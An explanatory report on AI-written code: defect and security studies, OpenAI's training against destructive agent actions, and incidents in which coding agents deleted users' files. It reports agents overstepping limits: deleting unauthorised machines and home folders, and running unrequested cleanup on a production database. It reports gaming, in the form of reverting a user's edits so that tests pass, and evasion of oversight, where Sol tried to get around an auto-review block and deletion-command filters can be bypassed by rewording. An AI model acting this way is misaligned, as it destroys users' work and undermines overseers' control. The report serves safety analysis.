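Improta and colleagues controlled for length when they tested, separately for each author, whether more complicated functions have more defects and security findings. In human Java code, the correlation between the number of branches and the number of defects was 0.49 before adjusting for length and 0.13 after, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For security findings, no adjusted correlation with any measure of complexity exceeded 0.21 for any author. Complicated code therefore has more defects mainly because it is longer. This analysis doesn't compare human and generated functions of equal length, so it can't show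 whether the advantage in C would remain in such a comparison.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of real repositories, also suggests that low-level languages are different. It reports that AI adds less security risk the closer the code is to the hardware. It attributes over 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample to people, but people may also have written most of the code.

### Dangerous functions in answers to C questions

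Lee, Ju and colleagues at Korea University compared human C code with code from newer models in *Human vs AI* (2026). They collected 113 questions, all newer than the models' training data, from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The human code was the first version of each accepted answer. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every question three times.

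The researchers then counted calls to "security-sensitive" functions, which are standard C functions that official guidelines describe as dangerous when misused. Three static-analysis tools judged which calls were unsafe. The last two rows of this table follow from the published counts:

| | Human | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive calls per program | 0.50 | 2.71 | 2.39 | 1.92 |
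| Share of those calls that were unsafe | 54% | 34% | 42% | 44% |
| Unsafe calls per program | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Unsafe calls per 1,000 lines | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 |

A model was less likely than a person to misuse a given sensitive function, but it used so many more sensitive functions that its programs had at least three times as many unsafe calls. The generated programs were also about three times as long, so the numbers of unsafe calls per line were nearly the same. They were longer partly because Lee and colleagues asked the models for complete programs, while a person on Stack Overflow may post only the few lines that matter.

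The human sample has only 57 sensitive calls, so the difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance. GPT-5's lower rate of misuse is more convincing. Taken together, these rates and the per-line figures don't suggest that current models write much more dangerous or much safer C than people do.

Lee and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to make its code more secure. The number of programs with an unsafe `strcpy` fell from nine to two, but the number with an unsafe `read`, which copies data from a file into memory, fell only from 13 to 12. `strcpy` has a safer substitute, whereas a programmer who uses `read` has to track how much memory is available. This resembles Tenzai's results for web applications, in which the agents avoided the flaws that a standard tool already prevents.

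### Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that older models got wrong

Improta and colleagues turned part of their collection into CQBench, a benchmark of 27,346 tasks on which the older models did badly. A task qualified if at least two models' versions each had three or more findings and shared at least one type of finding. The researchers gave 600 of these tasks, 200 per language, to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. Claude's code had ordinary defects in about 65% of the tasks and security findings in about 30%.

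These are not the rates a user should expect in everyday work. The human C functions show how strongly the selection matters: 8.9% of them have a security finding in the full collection, but 40% do in the CQBench sample. "Defect" is also a broad term that includes unused parameters, and the human versions had defects in 64% of the same tasks. The comparison with the human versions is more informative:

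| Language | Any security finding: human | Any security finding: Opus 4.8 | High-severity finding: human | High-severity finding: Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

Opus 4.8 was clearly worse than humans on severe findings only in Python, where 15 of its 200 functions were affected, compared with three of the human versions. Those findings were mostly command injection and the XML flaw that Semgrep may miss in human-written functions.

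The choice of tasks probably makes Opus 4.8 look worse relative to people. Improta and colleagues selected tasks for the failures of earlier models, not of people, and a new model may share weaknesses with older ones. In 62.8% of the tasks, Opus 4.8's code had at least one of the types of finding for which the task was chosen. SusVibes has the opposite bias, which makes models look better relative to people.

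Opus 4.8 also wrote much longer functions than the older models. Its functions were 95–99% as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and 79% as long in C. Its rate of severe findings in C was almost the same as the human rate. This would be expected if the older models had a lower rate in C because their functions were short, but a sample of difficult tasks can't establish whether that was the reason.

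### Pull requests with and without signs of AI

Programmers do much more with these models than write isolated functions. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compared 470 open-source pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub, counting 320 as written with AI and 150 as written by people alone. Those written with AI averaged 10.83 issues each, and the others averaged 6.45.

Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* gives the severity counts, and TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output* the ratios for logic and security:

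| Type of issue | Per 100 human pull requests | Per 100 AI pull requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 240 | 341 | 1.4 |
| Major | 257 | 447 | 1.7 |
| Logic and correctness | – | 194 | 1.75 |
| Security | – | – | 1.57 |

The 194 logic issues come from Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, an article that CodeRabbit sponsored.

If these figures are right, code written with AI has more severe flaws than human code, and logic errors increase slightly more than security issues. The hypothesis predicts a much larger gap in the same direction and few severe security flaws in generated code. The difference between 1.75 and 1.57 is too small to be strong evidence for the hypothesis.

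CodeRabbit couldn't observe who wrote the code, so it looked for signs of AI use, such as notes in commit messages (descriptions of recorded changes) or files left by AI coding tools, and assumed that people had written the rest. Some programmers remove such signs or never leave any, so the "human" group probably contains some generated code, which would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

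Other problems could exaggerate the difference. The issues are counted per pull request, not per line, and the article on Stack Overflow's blog says agents produce very large changes. If the AI pull requests were 1.7 times as long as the human ones, the total number of issues per line would be about the same in both groups. People may also use AI for different kinds of work, a problem that Improta and colleagues avoided by comparing human and AI versions of the same functions.

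The severity labels also deserve some scepticism. CodeRabbit reported an average of 2.4 critical issues per human pull request, which seems too many if "critical" has its ordinary meaning. The company classified the issues with its own system, and it sells an AI code review tool, so it has a commercial interest in finding many issues, particularly in generated code.

CodeRabbit's margins of error are also too narrow. CodeRabbit calculated them with a Poisson model, which assumes that issues occur independently at a constant rate. Under that model, with an average of 10.83 issues, only about one pull request in ten should have more than 15. In the AI group, about one in ten had more than 26, so issues evidently cluster in some pull requests.

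### What the docstring leaves out

The people who wrote the original functions knew things that their docstrings leave out, such as which other parts of the program would call each function, whether those parts had already checked the input, and what the project's users expected. In the Python collection, the average docstring is less than a third as long as the function it describes. A model that receives only the docstring has to guess the missing information.

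Suppose the human version of `refund_amount` is program B, which refunds only unshipped goods, and the model writes program A, which refunds everything. The docstring fits both, and the study would count both as free of security flaws. Improta and colleagues say they didn't measure whether the code was correct, since there are no tests for the nearly 800,000 functions.

CodeRabbit's category of logic errors comes closer, because a reviewer can notice that a change contradicts the surrounding code. But if the refund policy isn't written anywhere in the project, an automated reviewer has no more access to it than the model that wrote the change.

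The missing information may also affect the security results. A human author who knew that a function's callers reject negative numbers could safely leave out a second check. A model that leaves out the same check lacks the information to determine whether that is safe. Semgrep analyzes only the function, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

Static analysis can detect unused parameters, which are an indirect sign of missing behaviour because a parameter in the signature usually means that the human author had a use for it. In C, Clang-Tidy found about 17,400 unused parameters in the human functions, 52,900 in Qwen2.5-Coder's and 87,600 in DeepSeek-Coder's. Some of the models' shorter functions probably omitted something that the original did.

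Even this sign doesn't show what the user wanted. Pylint would warn that program A never uses `items`, which might lead a careful reader to ask about goods that have already shipped. But it would also warn that program B never uses `order`, and B may be exactly what the shop's owner wanted.

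## Training coding agents not to destroy data

A program can pass every scan for security flaws and still lose its users' data. Suppose the owner of the online shop asks a model to rename the `phone` column of the customer table to `mobile`. Here are two ways to do it:

```sql
-- Version 1
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN mobile TEXT;

-- Version 2
ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN phone TO mobile;
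```

Both versions leave the table with a `mobile` column and no `phone` column, so both would pass a test on an empty database. On the real database, version 1 erases every customer's phone number.

The studies described so far count vulnerabilities, defects and failed tests in generated code. None reports how often generated programs lose records, so they don't show whether data-loss defects are rare. Tenzai did find one, in the shop where a visitor who hadn't logged in could delete any product.

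OpenAI has published figures on data loss that happens when a coding agent deletes or overwrites data as it works, rather than through a defect in the program it writes. The two kinds overlap when an agent writes version 1 and then runs it on the shop's live database. But an agent that is careful with its own commands can still write a program that loses data, so OpenAI's figures are evidence only about the commands.

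### Rewarding an agent for leaving edits alone

Most projects use Git to record versions of their files. Programmers "commit" a change to record it, and until then the change may exist in only one place. The command `git reset --hard` returns files to the last commit and discards later changes, and `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) warns that requests as simple as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run such commands.

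OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that the user had made during the task. Say the shop's owner has asked Codex to add gift cards to the checkout. While Codex works, the owner opens `refunds.py` and extends the time limit for refunds from 14 days to 30. An old test still expects 14 days, so it now fails. Codex could leave the file alone and mention the failing test, or it could run this:

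```bash
git restore refunds.py    # back to the last recorded version: 14 days
```

The test passes again, and the owner's edit is gone.

Earlier training may have encouraged coding agents to undo other people's edits. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), GPT-5-Codex learned through reinforcement learning to run tests repeatedly until they pass. Undoing someone else's unfinished edit can be a quick way to make the tests pass.

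For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning:

1. Codex starts on a programming task.
2. A "user model", which plays the part of the user, makes edits that conflict with Codex's work.
3. Codex continues with the task and earns a reward if it doesn't revert those edits.

The system card doesn't give the size of this reward, which matters when the agent can't both keep the edit and finish the task. If passing the tests earned 1 point and keeping the edit earned 0.5, an attempt that destroyed the edit and passed would score higher than one that kept the edit and failed, so training would still favour destroying the edit. If keeping the edit earned 2 points, training would favour keeping it.

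The agent doesn't have to know why the owner wants 30 days, because leaving other people's changes alone is a general requirement.

### High scores on one test and low scores on another

OpenAI also developed a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66 and GPT-5.2-Codex 0.76, where 1 is best. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) continues the series and adds a second test, in which an agent has to undo its own work after a long session without touching the user's:

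| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Second test: preserves the user's work | Second test: perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Scores on the first test rose considerably, but training with a simulated user may not explain the whole increase. The largest increase came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training as before, plus new instructions in the Codex program that tell the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI later disclosed that it had tested earlier models with extra cautious prompting. To separate the effects of the training and the prompting,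 OpenAI would have to compare two copies of one model, only one of which had trained with the simulated user, but the cards contain no such comparison.

Even the higher scores leave room for accidents. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the improvement to 0.88 as welcome but notes that 12% of cases remain.

GPT-5.3-Codex did far worse on the second test, preserving the user's work in only 8% of cases. Suppose the owner changes the refund limit and later tells Codex to undo the gift cards. The obvious command is `git reset --hard`, which removes both the uncommitted gift-card code and the owner's edit. To undo only the gift cards, the agent has to work out which changes in the project are its own. A model that has learned only to leave edits alone has had little practice at this.

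OpenAI then trained its agents on this task too, and GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work in 57% of cases. The sessions in this test are deliberately difficult, so the figures don't show how often users lose work in practice. But one model's scores of 0.88 and 0.08 suggest that the first kind of training taught it a fairly narrow habit. SafeCoder's training was similarly limited, and mostly helped with the types of weakness it covered.

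For the GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, OpenAI dropped the extra cautious prompting and relied on training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, an avoidance score of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same round of tests. It also reports a stricter score, which counts a run only if the model both completes the task correctly and overwrites nothing. Both models scored 0.44. If the scores are shares of runs, 100 runs by Sol divide as follows:

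- 17 overwrite data that the model should have kept.
- 39 preserve the data but don't complete the task correctly.
- 44 preserve the data and complete the task.

For GPT-5.5, the corresponding numbers are 12, 44 and 44. The avoidance score alone can therefore make a model look better than it is, because an agent that does nothing won't overwrite any data, just as an empty function has no vulnerabilities.

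These numbers fit one part of the hypothesis, because failures to complete the task were more than twice as common as data losses. But OpenAI chose challenging tasks and planted the conflicting changes, and failing a task is different from misjudging something the user never mentioned. Losing data in 17 of 100 runs is also hard to call "few", even on a hard test.

### Deleting the wrong machines

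The GPT-5.6 card also describes an incident from OpenAI's own use of the model. A user had given Sol permission to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server), which OpenAI calls machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them in the namespace (a separate group of named resources) where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking.

Sol shut down the programs running on those machines and forcibly removed their worktrees, which are extra working copies of a repository that may contain uncommitted changes. After the user objected, Sol stopped and acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be gone.

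The user named the three machines exactly and left out only what Sol should do if it couldn't find them. Permission to delete those three did not extend to any others, though the user didn't say so. A human administrator might have searched another namespace or asked the user, but would have been very unlikely to pick three substitutes.

Sol didn't need to know the project's details to respect this limit, because permission to delete one thing is almost never permission to delete another. The limit is therefore a general requirement, so this case counts against the hypothesis.

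### Deleting the home directory

Within a week of the card's publication on 9 July, developers reported that Sol had deleted their files. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes complaints from three of them. The technology investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on a Mac, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave a cause in a 16 July statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The environment variable `HOME` is a named value that programs can look up to find the user's home folder, and `$HOME` in a command stands for that folder's location. He said Sol tried to point `HOME` at a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the real home folder.

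The statement doesn't include the commands, but an error like this could arise as follows:

```bash
# First command: use a temporary home folder for a test
export HOME=/tmp/test-home
run_tests

# Later command, in a new shell where HOME has its original value
rm -rf "$HOME"            # deletes /Users/ana, not /tmp/test-home
```

A shell is the program that runs typed commands, and changing a variable in one shell doesn't change it in another that starts separately. The last line would be harmless in the first shell but disastrous in the second.

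Cleaning up implicitly covers only what the agent created for its own use, and Sol probably did not misread that limit. If Sottiaux's account is right, the model was trying to delete a temporary folder and got the location wrong. No user would want a program to erase their home folder, so the deletion violated a very general requirement, and a more detailed request would probably not have prevented it.

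Another developer, Bruno Lemos, complained after losing a production database, the live database that an application's users depend on. A mistaken `$HOME` doesn't obviously explain this loss. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), a Chinese article on the deletions, reports that Lemos had asked only for a small set of test data to try the application locally. Sol produced the data and ran the tests, then began a series of cleanup operations nobody had requested. Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier.

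If that account is accurate, Sol overstepped a limit that Lemos hadn't stated, which was that any cleanup should remove only the test data. To respect that limit, the agent needed to know that it was cleaning the project's live database.

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how often such accidents happen. Sottiaux mentioned "a handful of reports", and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* relays OpenAI's view that the deletions were extremely rare. But OpenAI did not say how many sessions there were in total, and some people who lose files may never report the loss.

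### Allowed unless forbidden

OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mainly to models being too eager to complete the task and interpreting the user's instructions so loosely that they take anything not "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited" as permitted. This behaviour includes carelessly destroying data beyond the scope of the task. OpenAI found that Sol overstepped the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and that this tendency could be stronger when the system's instructions emphasised persistence.

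An agent that reads instructions permissively treats every action the user has not forbidden as allowed, whereas the user usually means to allow only the requested actions and whatever those clearly require. The difference is small for most work but very large for deletion, because no user can list every machine, file and database that the agent should keep.

This explanation fits the virtual machine case very well. The user had forbidden nothing, and the agent deleted three other machines to achieve something that looked like the goal. The explanation also fits Lemos's account. In both cases, the agent filled a gap in its instructions with an assumption, much as a model might assume that a shop wants to refund shipped goods. Deleted uncommitted work may be impossible to recover, whereas a wrong refund rule is fairly easy to correct if somebody notices it early.

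An agent that can run commands may destroy data by guessing wrongly what the user wants, so data loss and missing the intended behaviour are not as separate as the hypothesis suggests.

The `$HOME` deletions fit the explanation less well, since nothing suggests that Sol treated erasing a home folder as permitted. The explanation also doesn't account for every user report. On OpenAI's forum, a user in the thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* had told Codex to delete unnecessary files in the project folder. Codex reportedly began deleting files all over the C: drive, and 700 GB disappeared. The user had specified the folder, so if the report is accurate, the agent either ignored the instruction or made a mistake in carrying it out.

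Training an agent to ask before every uncertain step would reduce the damage from reading instructions permissively, but the agent would constantly interrupt the user. OpenAI treats unnecessary requests for confirmation as a fault and tests for them separately. An agent has to recognise which gaps in its instructions are dangerous enough to justify a question. Deletion is one of the clearer cases because the user often can't undo it.

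### Sandboxes and confirmation

A sandbox limits the damage without depending on the model's judgement. When Codex runs on a user's computer, the operating system by default prevents its commands from changing files outside the project folder or using the network. In the cloud, Codex works in an isolated container with no access to the user's computer.

The default sandbox should stop a command that deletes the home folder, whether the agent misread its instructions or confused two locations. It also blocks the network, which keeps the agent away from remote machines. But the owner's edit to `refunds.py` is inside the project, where Codex must be able to change files, so the sandbox doesn't protect it. The training with conflicting edits addresses this gap.

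A sandbox also gives no protection when it is off, and people have a reason to turn it off if it gets in the way of ordinary work. Sottiaux said the deletions were most common in "full access" mode, without a sandbox and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. One user on the Windows thread had turned on full access because Codex couldn't create files in the sandbox without running Python scripts. About 240 GB of files then disappeared from the user's D: drive.

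Codex can also ask for approval before it runs a command. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a mode introduced in July 2026 that lets Codex read files freely but requires the user's consent to write. Asking for approval helps only if the user understands the command. Someone who has just watched Codex create a temporary home folder could easily approve `rm -rf "$HOME"` because it looks like cleanup after a test.

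A further protection recognises dangerous commands by their text and blocks them whatever the user's approval settings. On 16 July OpenAI extended it to more forms of forced deletion, according to Vaughan. Such a check could still miss a command that has the same effect but looks different:

```bash
rm -rf ~                  # ~ means the home folder
dir=~; rm -rf "$dir"      # deletes the same folder
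```

By August, OpenAI had made several other changes. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Decoder, reports that Codex now checks what a deletion command will delete before running it, and that users can no longer switch on full access by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* also reports an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `HOME` for temporary folders, and further reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour.

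Checking the actual target handles the `$HOME` error better than matching the command's text, because both lines above lead to the same folder. But this check can't show whether the owner still needs a file in the project folder or whether machine 5 is an acceptable substitute for machine 1. Neither summary includes measurements from before and after the changes.

Users on the Windows thread asked for other protections, such as a preview of large deletions and moving files to the recycle bin instead of erasing them. A recycle bin works even when the agent, the automatic checks and the user have all made the same mistake. It wouldn't bring back a deleted database, so the owner also needs a backup, as Lemos had.

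### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes broader training than the exercise with conflicting edits. The training included examples of common sense in a model acting as an agent and penalised unauthorised actions across many tasks.

OpenAI tested Sol and a newer model, Astra, in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. With a policy that told the models when to obtain the user's approval, Astra's rate stayed at 0.0% and Sol's fell to 0.0%, the rate Astra's training had achieved without the policy. The policy is on by default.

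Those tests used email, web browsing, project management and sales applications, not a terminal, where one short command can erase a disk. The closest evidence on coding comes from a simulation based on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. Astra and Sol each continued the same conversations, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automatic check flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. Serious misbehaviour includes deleting cloud data without approval, disabling security systems and uploading sensitive data, and the card has no separate count for deletions.

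Auto-review also protects users better if the agent accepts its decisions. In a test that began just after auto-review had blocked an action, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that passing such tests doesn't prove the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

The improvement may not extend to all the newer models. A user called lasertiger filed a bug report titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* about GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family. (Systemd starts and manages the programs on a Linux computer, and containers are isolated environments in which programs run.) This is only one user's account, but if it is accurate, the agent again went far beyond a short and fairly clear request.

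OpenAI's figures cover only its own models, so they don't show whether Claude or Gemini is safer. According to a headline that the site Borecraft reposted in August 2026, Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory after a variable mix-up, reportedly while the developer was testing safeguards against deletion.

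## Vague function descriptions and the model's single reading

When GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find the virtual machines it was supposed to delete, it guessed, and the user noticed because work might have been lost. A wrong guess about what a function should do is harder to notice because the program runs and nothing disappears. It is easier to study, though, because researchers can give a model the same description many times, run every program it writes and compare the results.

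Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, did this with three models and found that the programs often agree with one another and are all wrong. Their main example is task 294 of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Here are two ways to read it:

```python
def largest_number(values):
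    return max(v for v in values if isinstance(v, (int, float)))

def largest_integer(values):
    return max(v for v in values if isinstance(v, int))
```

For the list `[3, "kettle", 7.5, 5]`, the first function returns 7.5 and the second returns 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote the first version, but MBPP's tests accept only the second.

Most people would probably have made the same guess as the model, since nothing in the description suggests ignoring decimals. The program is wrong only in the sense that it differs from what the author of the task had in mind. But a user who wanted the largest integer could ask ten times, get ten programs that behave the same way, and take that consistency as a sign that the code is right.

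### Counting the readings

Richter and Papadakis write I(*d*) for the set of programs that are feasible interpretations of a description *d*. This set includes the intended program, *P*\*.

To count readings, they need a test for whether two programs do the same thing. They call *P* and *P′* equivalent on a set of test inputs *T* if *P*(*x*) = *P′*(*x*) for every input *x* in *T*. Programs with different code can therefore be equivalent, depending on which inputs are in *T*. The two functions above are equivalent on `[3, "kettle", 5]`, because both return 5, and their outputs differ only on a list whose largest number is a decimal.

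Semantic collapse occurs when all the programs a model writes for a function description behave the same way, although the description allows several behaviours. The collapse is benign if the programs do what the user intended and detrimental if they don't. A reader can't tell which it is from the programs alone.

The procedure for detecting collapse amounts to this:

```python
def find_readings(description, k):
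    found = []                              # one program for each reading
    for _ in range(k):
        program = model(description)
        if not any(same_results(program, p) for p in found):
            found.append(program)
        if len(found) > 1:
            break                           # two readings: no collapse
    return found                            # one program left: collapse
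```

One deviating program is enough to rule out collapse, so the loop often stops early. Confirming collapse takes all *k* samples, and even then the next program might be different. Suppose the model has a probability ε of writing a program with some other behaviour. The chance that *k* independent samples all miss it is (1 − ε)^*k*. To keep that chance at or below δ, the researcher needs

*k* = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

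samples, where the brackets mean rounding up. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 299. So after about 300 identical results, one can be 95% confident that other readings have a combined probability of at most 1%.

Richter and Papadakis estimate that 300 samples for each of 378 MBPP tasks would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They mostly used ten samples per task, which cost about $13. By the same formula, ten identical programs show only that other readings probably make up less than 26% of what the model would write. "Collapse" in their results therefore means a strong preference for one reading, and some cases of collapse disappear with more samples. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP tasks, the share of tasks that collapsed onto a wrong reading fell from 11.1% with ten samples to 8.5% with 25.

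### What happens when descriptions get vaguer

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, an open model. They gave each model the original tasks from three collections and altered versions of them. The 378 MBPP tasks had three altered versions each: one with ambiguous wording, one with missing requirements and one with contradictory requirements. The 164 HumanEval tasks and 182 programming-competition problems from LiveCodeBench had one underspecified version each. The tests stayed the same, so a program counted as correct only if it did what the original description specified.

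Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass@1 on MBPP fell from 79.7% to 44.0% with ambiguous descriptions and to 39.1% with incomplete ones. More attempts helped little, since with 25 programs for each ambiguous description, at least one was right for only 52.1% of the tasks.

The published figures for GPT-4.1-mini show both the loss of correct answers and the rise in detrimental collapse:

| Altered descriptions | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, altered | Wrong collapse, original | Wrong collapse, altered |
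|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 75.8% | 36.4% | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 75.8% | 32.7% | 11.1% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 75.8% | 11.2% | 11.1% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval | 84.1% | 71.4% | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.1% | 25.2% | 32.4% | 31.9% |

The three models converged on a wrong reading in 23% to 55% of the altered MBPP tasks, depending on the model. Richter and Papadakis compare this with 10–11% of the original tasks, but elsewhere they give 10–16%. The wider range better fits their smallest reported increase, a factor of 1.45.

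The fall in pass@1 is partly due to missing information. If a description no longer states a requirement that the tests still check, a human programmer would also have to guess, though the study has no human programmers for comparison. The contradictory descriptions are a special case because no program can satisfy both halves.

A programmer who sees two possible readings of a description can mention them, and a model that sampled programs for both would at least reveal the problem to anyone who compared them. Programs for the altered descriptions did disagree more, 2.79 times as much on average as programs for the originals. But in half to three quarters of the altered MBPP tasks (the collapse rate), all ten samples still behaved the same way, whether right or wrong.

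This undermines several methods for catching errors. DeepMind's AlphaCode, for example, writes many programs, groups them by behaviour and picks its answer from the largest group. If all the programs behave in the same wrong way, there is only one group and the answer will be wrong. Other tools ask the user a question when the programs behave differently. In a simulated dialogue, one such tool asked nothing about the tasks for which all the programs behaved the same way.

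A new function doesn't come with official tests as MBPP's tasks do, so such tools usually have a model generate the inputs on which to compare programs. When Richter and Papadakis did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 1,000 inputs per task, detrimental collapse became slightly more common on the altered MBPP and HumanEval tasks. The generated inputs were slightly worse at distinguishing the programs.

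### Why worked examples help

The vaguer descriptions had little effect on LiveCodeBench results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass@1 fell by 2.3 points, and for all three models the rate of detrimental collapse stayed the same or fell slightly. That rate was already high, at 18–32%, probably because the problems are difficult. A model that repeats the same faulty algorithm has failed to solve the problem rather than misjudged what the user wanted.

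Richter and Papadakis attribute the small effect to the examples in these problems, which show an input and the correct output. For instance, one LiveCodeBench problem requires finding the smallest possible sum of *n* distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to *k*. The altered version omits "distinct positive", so taken literally it has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum as low as one likes. But the description still gives 18 as the answer for *n* = 5 and *k* = 4. This is the sum of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and a model that checks the example can recover both missing words.

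An example could do the same for the online shop. The owner might add to the request that a customer who buys a $40 kettle and a $60 lamp, then cancels after the kettle has shipped, gets $60 back. That sentence rules out program A, which refunds the full $110. But an example only helps if the readings give different results for it. With free shipping and nothing sent yet, both programs refund $100, so that order would not show which program the owner wants.

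### The most probable reading

For the refund function, the model writes one policy or the other, and it tends to choose the reading to which it assigns the highest probability. People sometimes describe generated code as "the average of the training data", but averaging the two policies would produce a rule that no shop has, a refund of $85, halfway between $110 and $60.

Suppose 60% of the owners who send this request want program A and 40% want program B, and their requests are word for word the same. One model always writes A. Another writes A for 60% of the requests and B for 40%, at random. Out of 100 owners, the following numbers get the program they want:

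| | Model that always writes A | Model that writes both in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 60 owners who want A | 60 | 36 |
| 40 owners who want B | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 52 |

For a single attempt, always writing A is the better policy. When the requests are identical, no rule for guessing can be right more than 60% of the time. Collapse is therefore what one would expect from a model trained to be right as often as possible on the first attempt, and is not in itself a malfunction.

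With the first model, the 40 owners who want B get the wrong program every time, however often they ask. With the second, an owner who wants B and asks five times has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. The variation in the second model's programs also shows that the request has more than one reading. Ten of its programs would all follow the same reading only about 0.6% of the time, so Richter and Papadakis's procedure would almost never report collapse. For an even chance of ten identical results, a model would have to choose the favoured reading about 93% of the time.

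The tested models must therefore have strongly favored one reading on many of the vague tasks. This doesn't prove that they favored it more strongly than users do. Each MBPP task has one official answer, and nobody has surveyed how many people would want each alternative. For the mixed list, for example, nearly everyone might want the largest number.

The sampling settings explain little of the lopsidedness. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into each choice of token. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the choice between A and B depends on a single token, the researchers' usual setting of 0.8 turns a 60/40 split into roughly 62/38. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, GPT-4.1-mini still collapsed onto a wrong reading in 10.3% of the original MBPP tasks.

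"Most probable" can also refer to either a reading or a single program, and the two can differ. There is essentially one way to write program A, `return order.total_paid`, but many ways to write program B, with a loop, a filter or a sum. If the model gives A's single version a probability of 40% and spreads the other 60% evenly over twenty versions of B, each version of B gets 3%. B is then the most probable reading, even though A's version is the most probable program. A system that looks for the most probable program would return A, and one that samples would usually return B. Looking for the most probable program therefore favors readings with one short, obvious implementation.

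### How training can turn a preference into a rule

Richter and Papadakis show that collapse happens but leave its causes to later work. They point out that we can't tell from a model's programs whether it rejected other readings or never considered them. Other research suggests that post-training makes models more lopsided.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard mathematics. Much reinforcement learning rewards good answers but penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

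π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(β · *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*,

where π₀ is the probability before this training, *r* is the reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is larger when the penalty for moving away is weaker.

Suppose the model starts with a 60% chance of writing program A and a 40% chance of writing program B, and the reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With β = 10, the probability of A rises to 92%. With β = 20, it is almost 99%, and with β = 50, the model writes B about once in 33,000 programs. The gap in reward could come from a slight majority among the people whose judgements trained the reward system, so a 60/40 split among them can lead the model to choose A almost every time.

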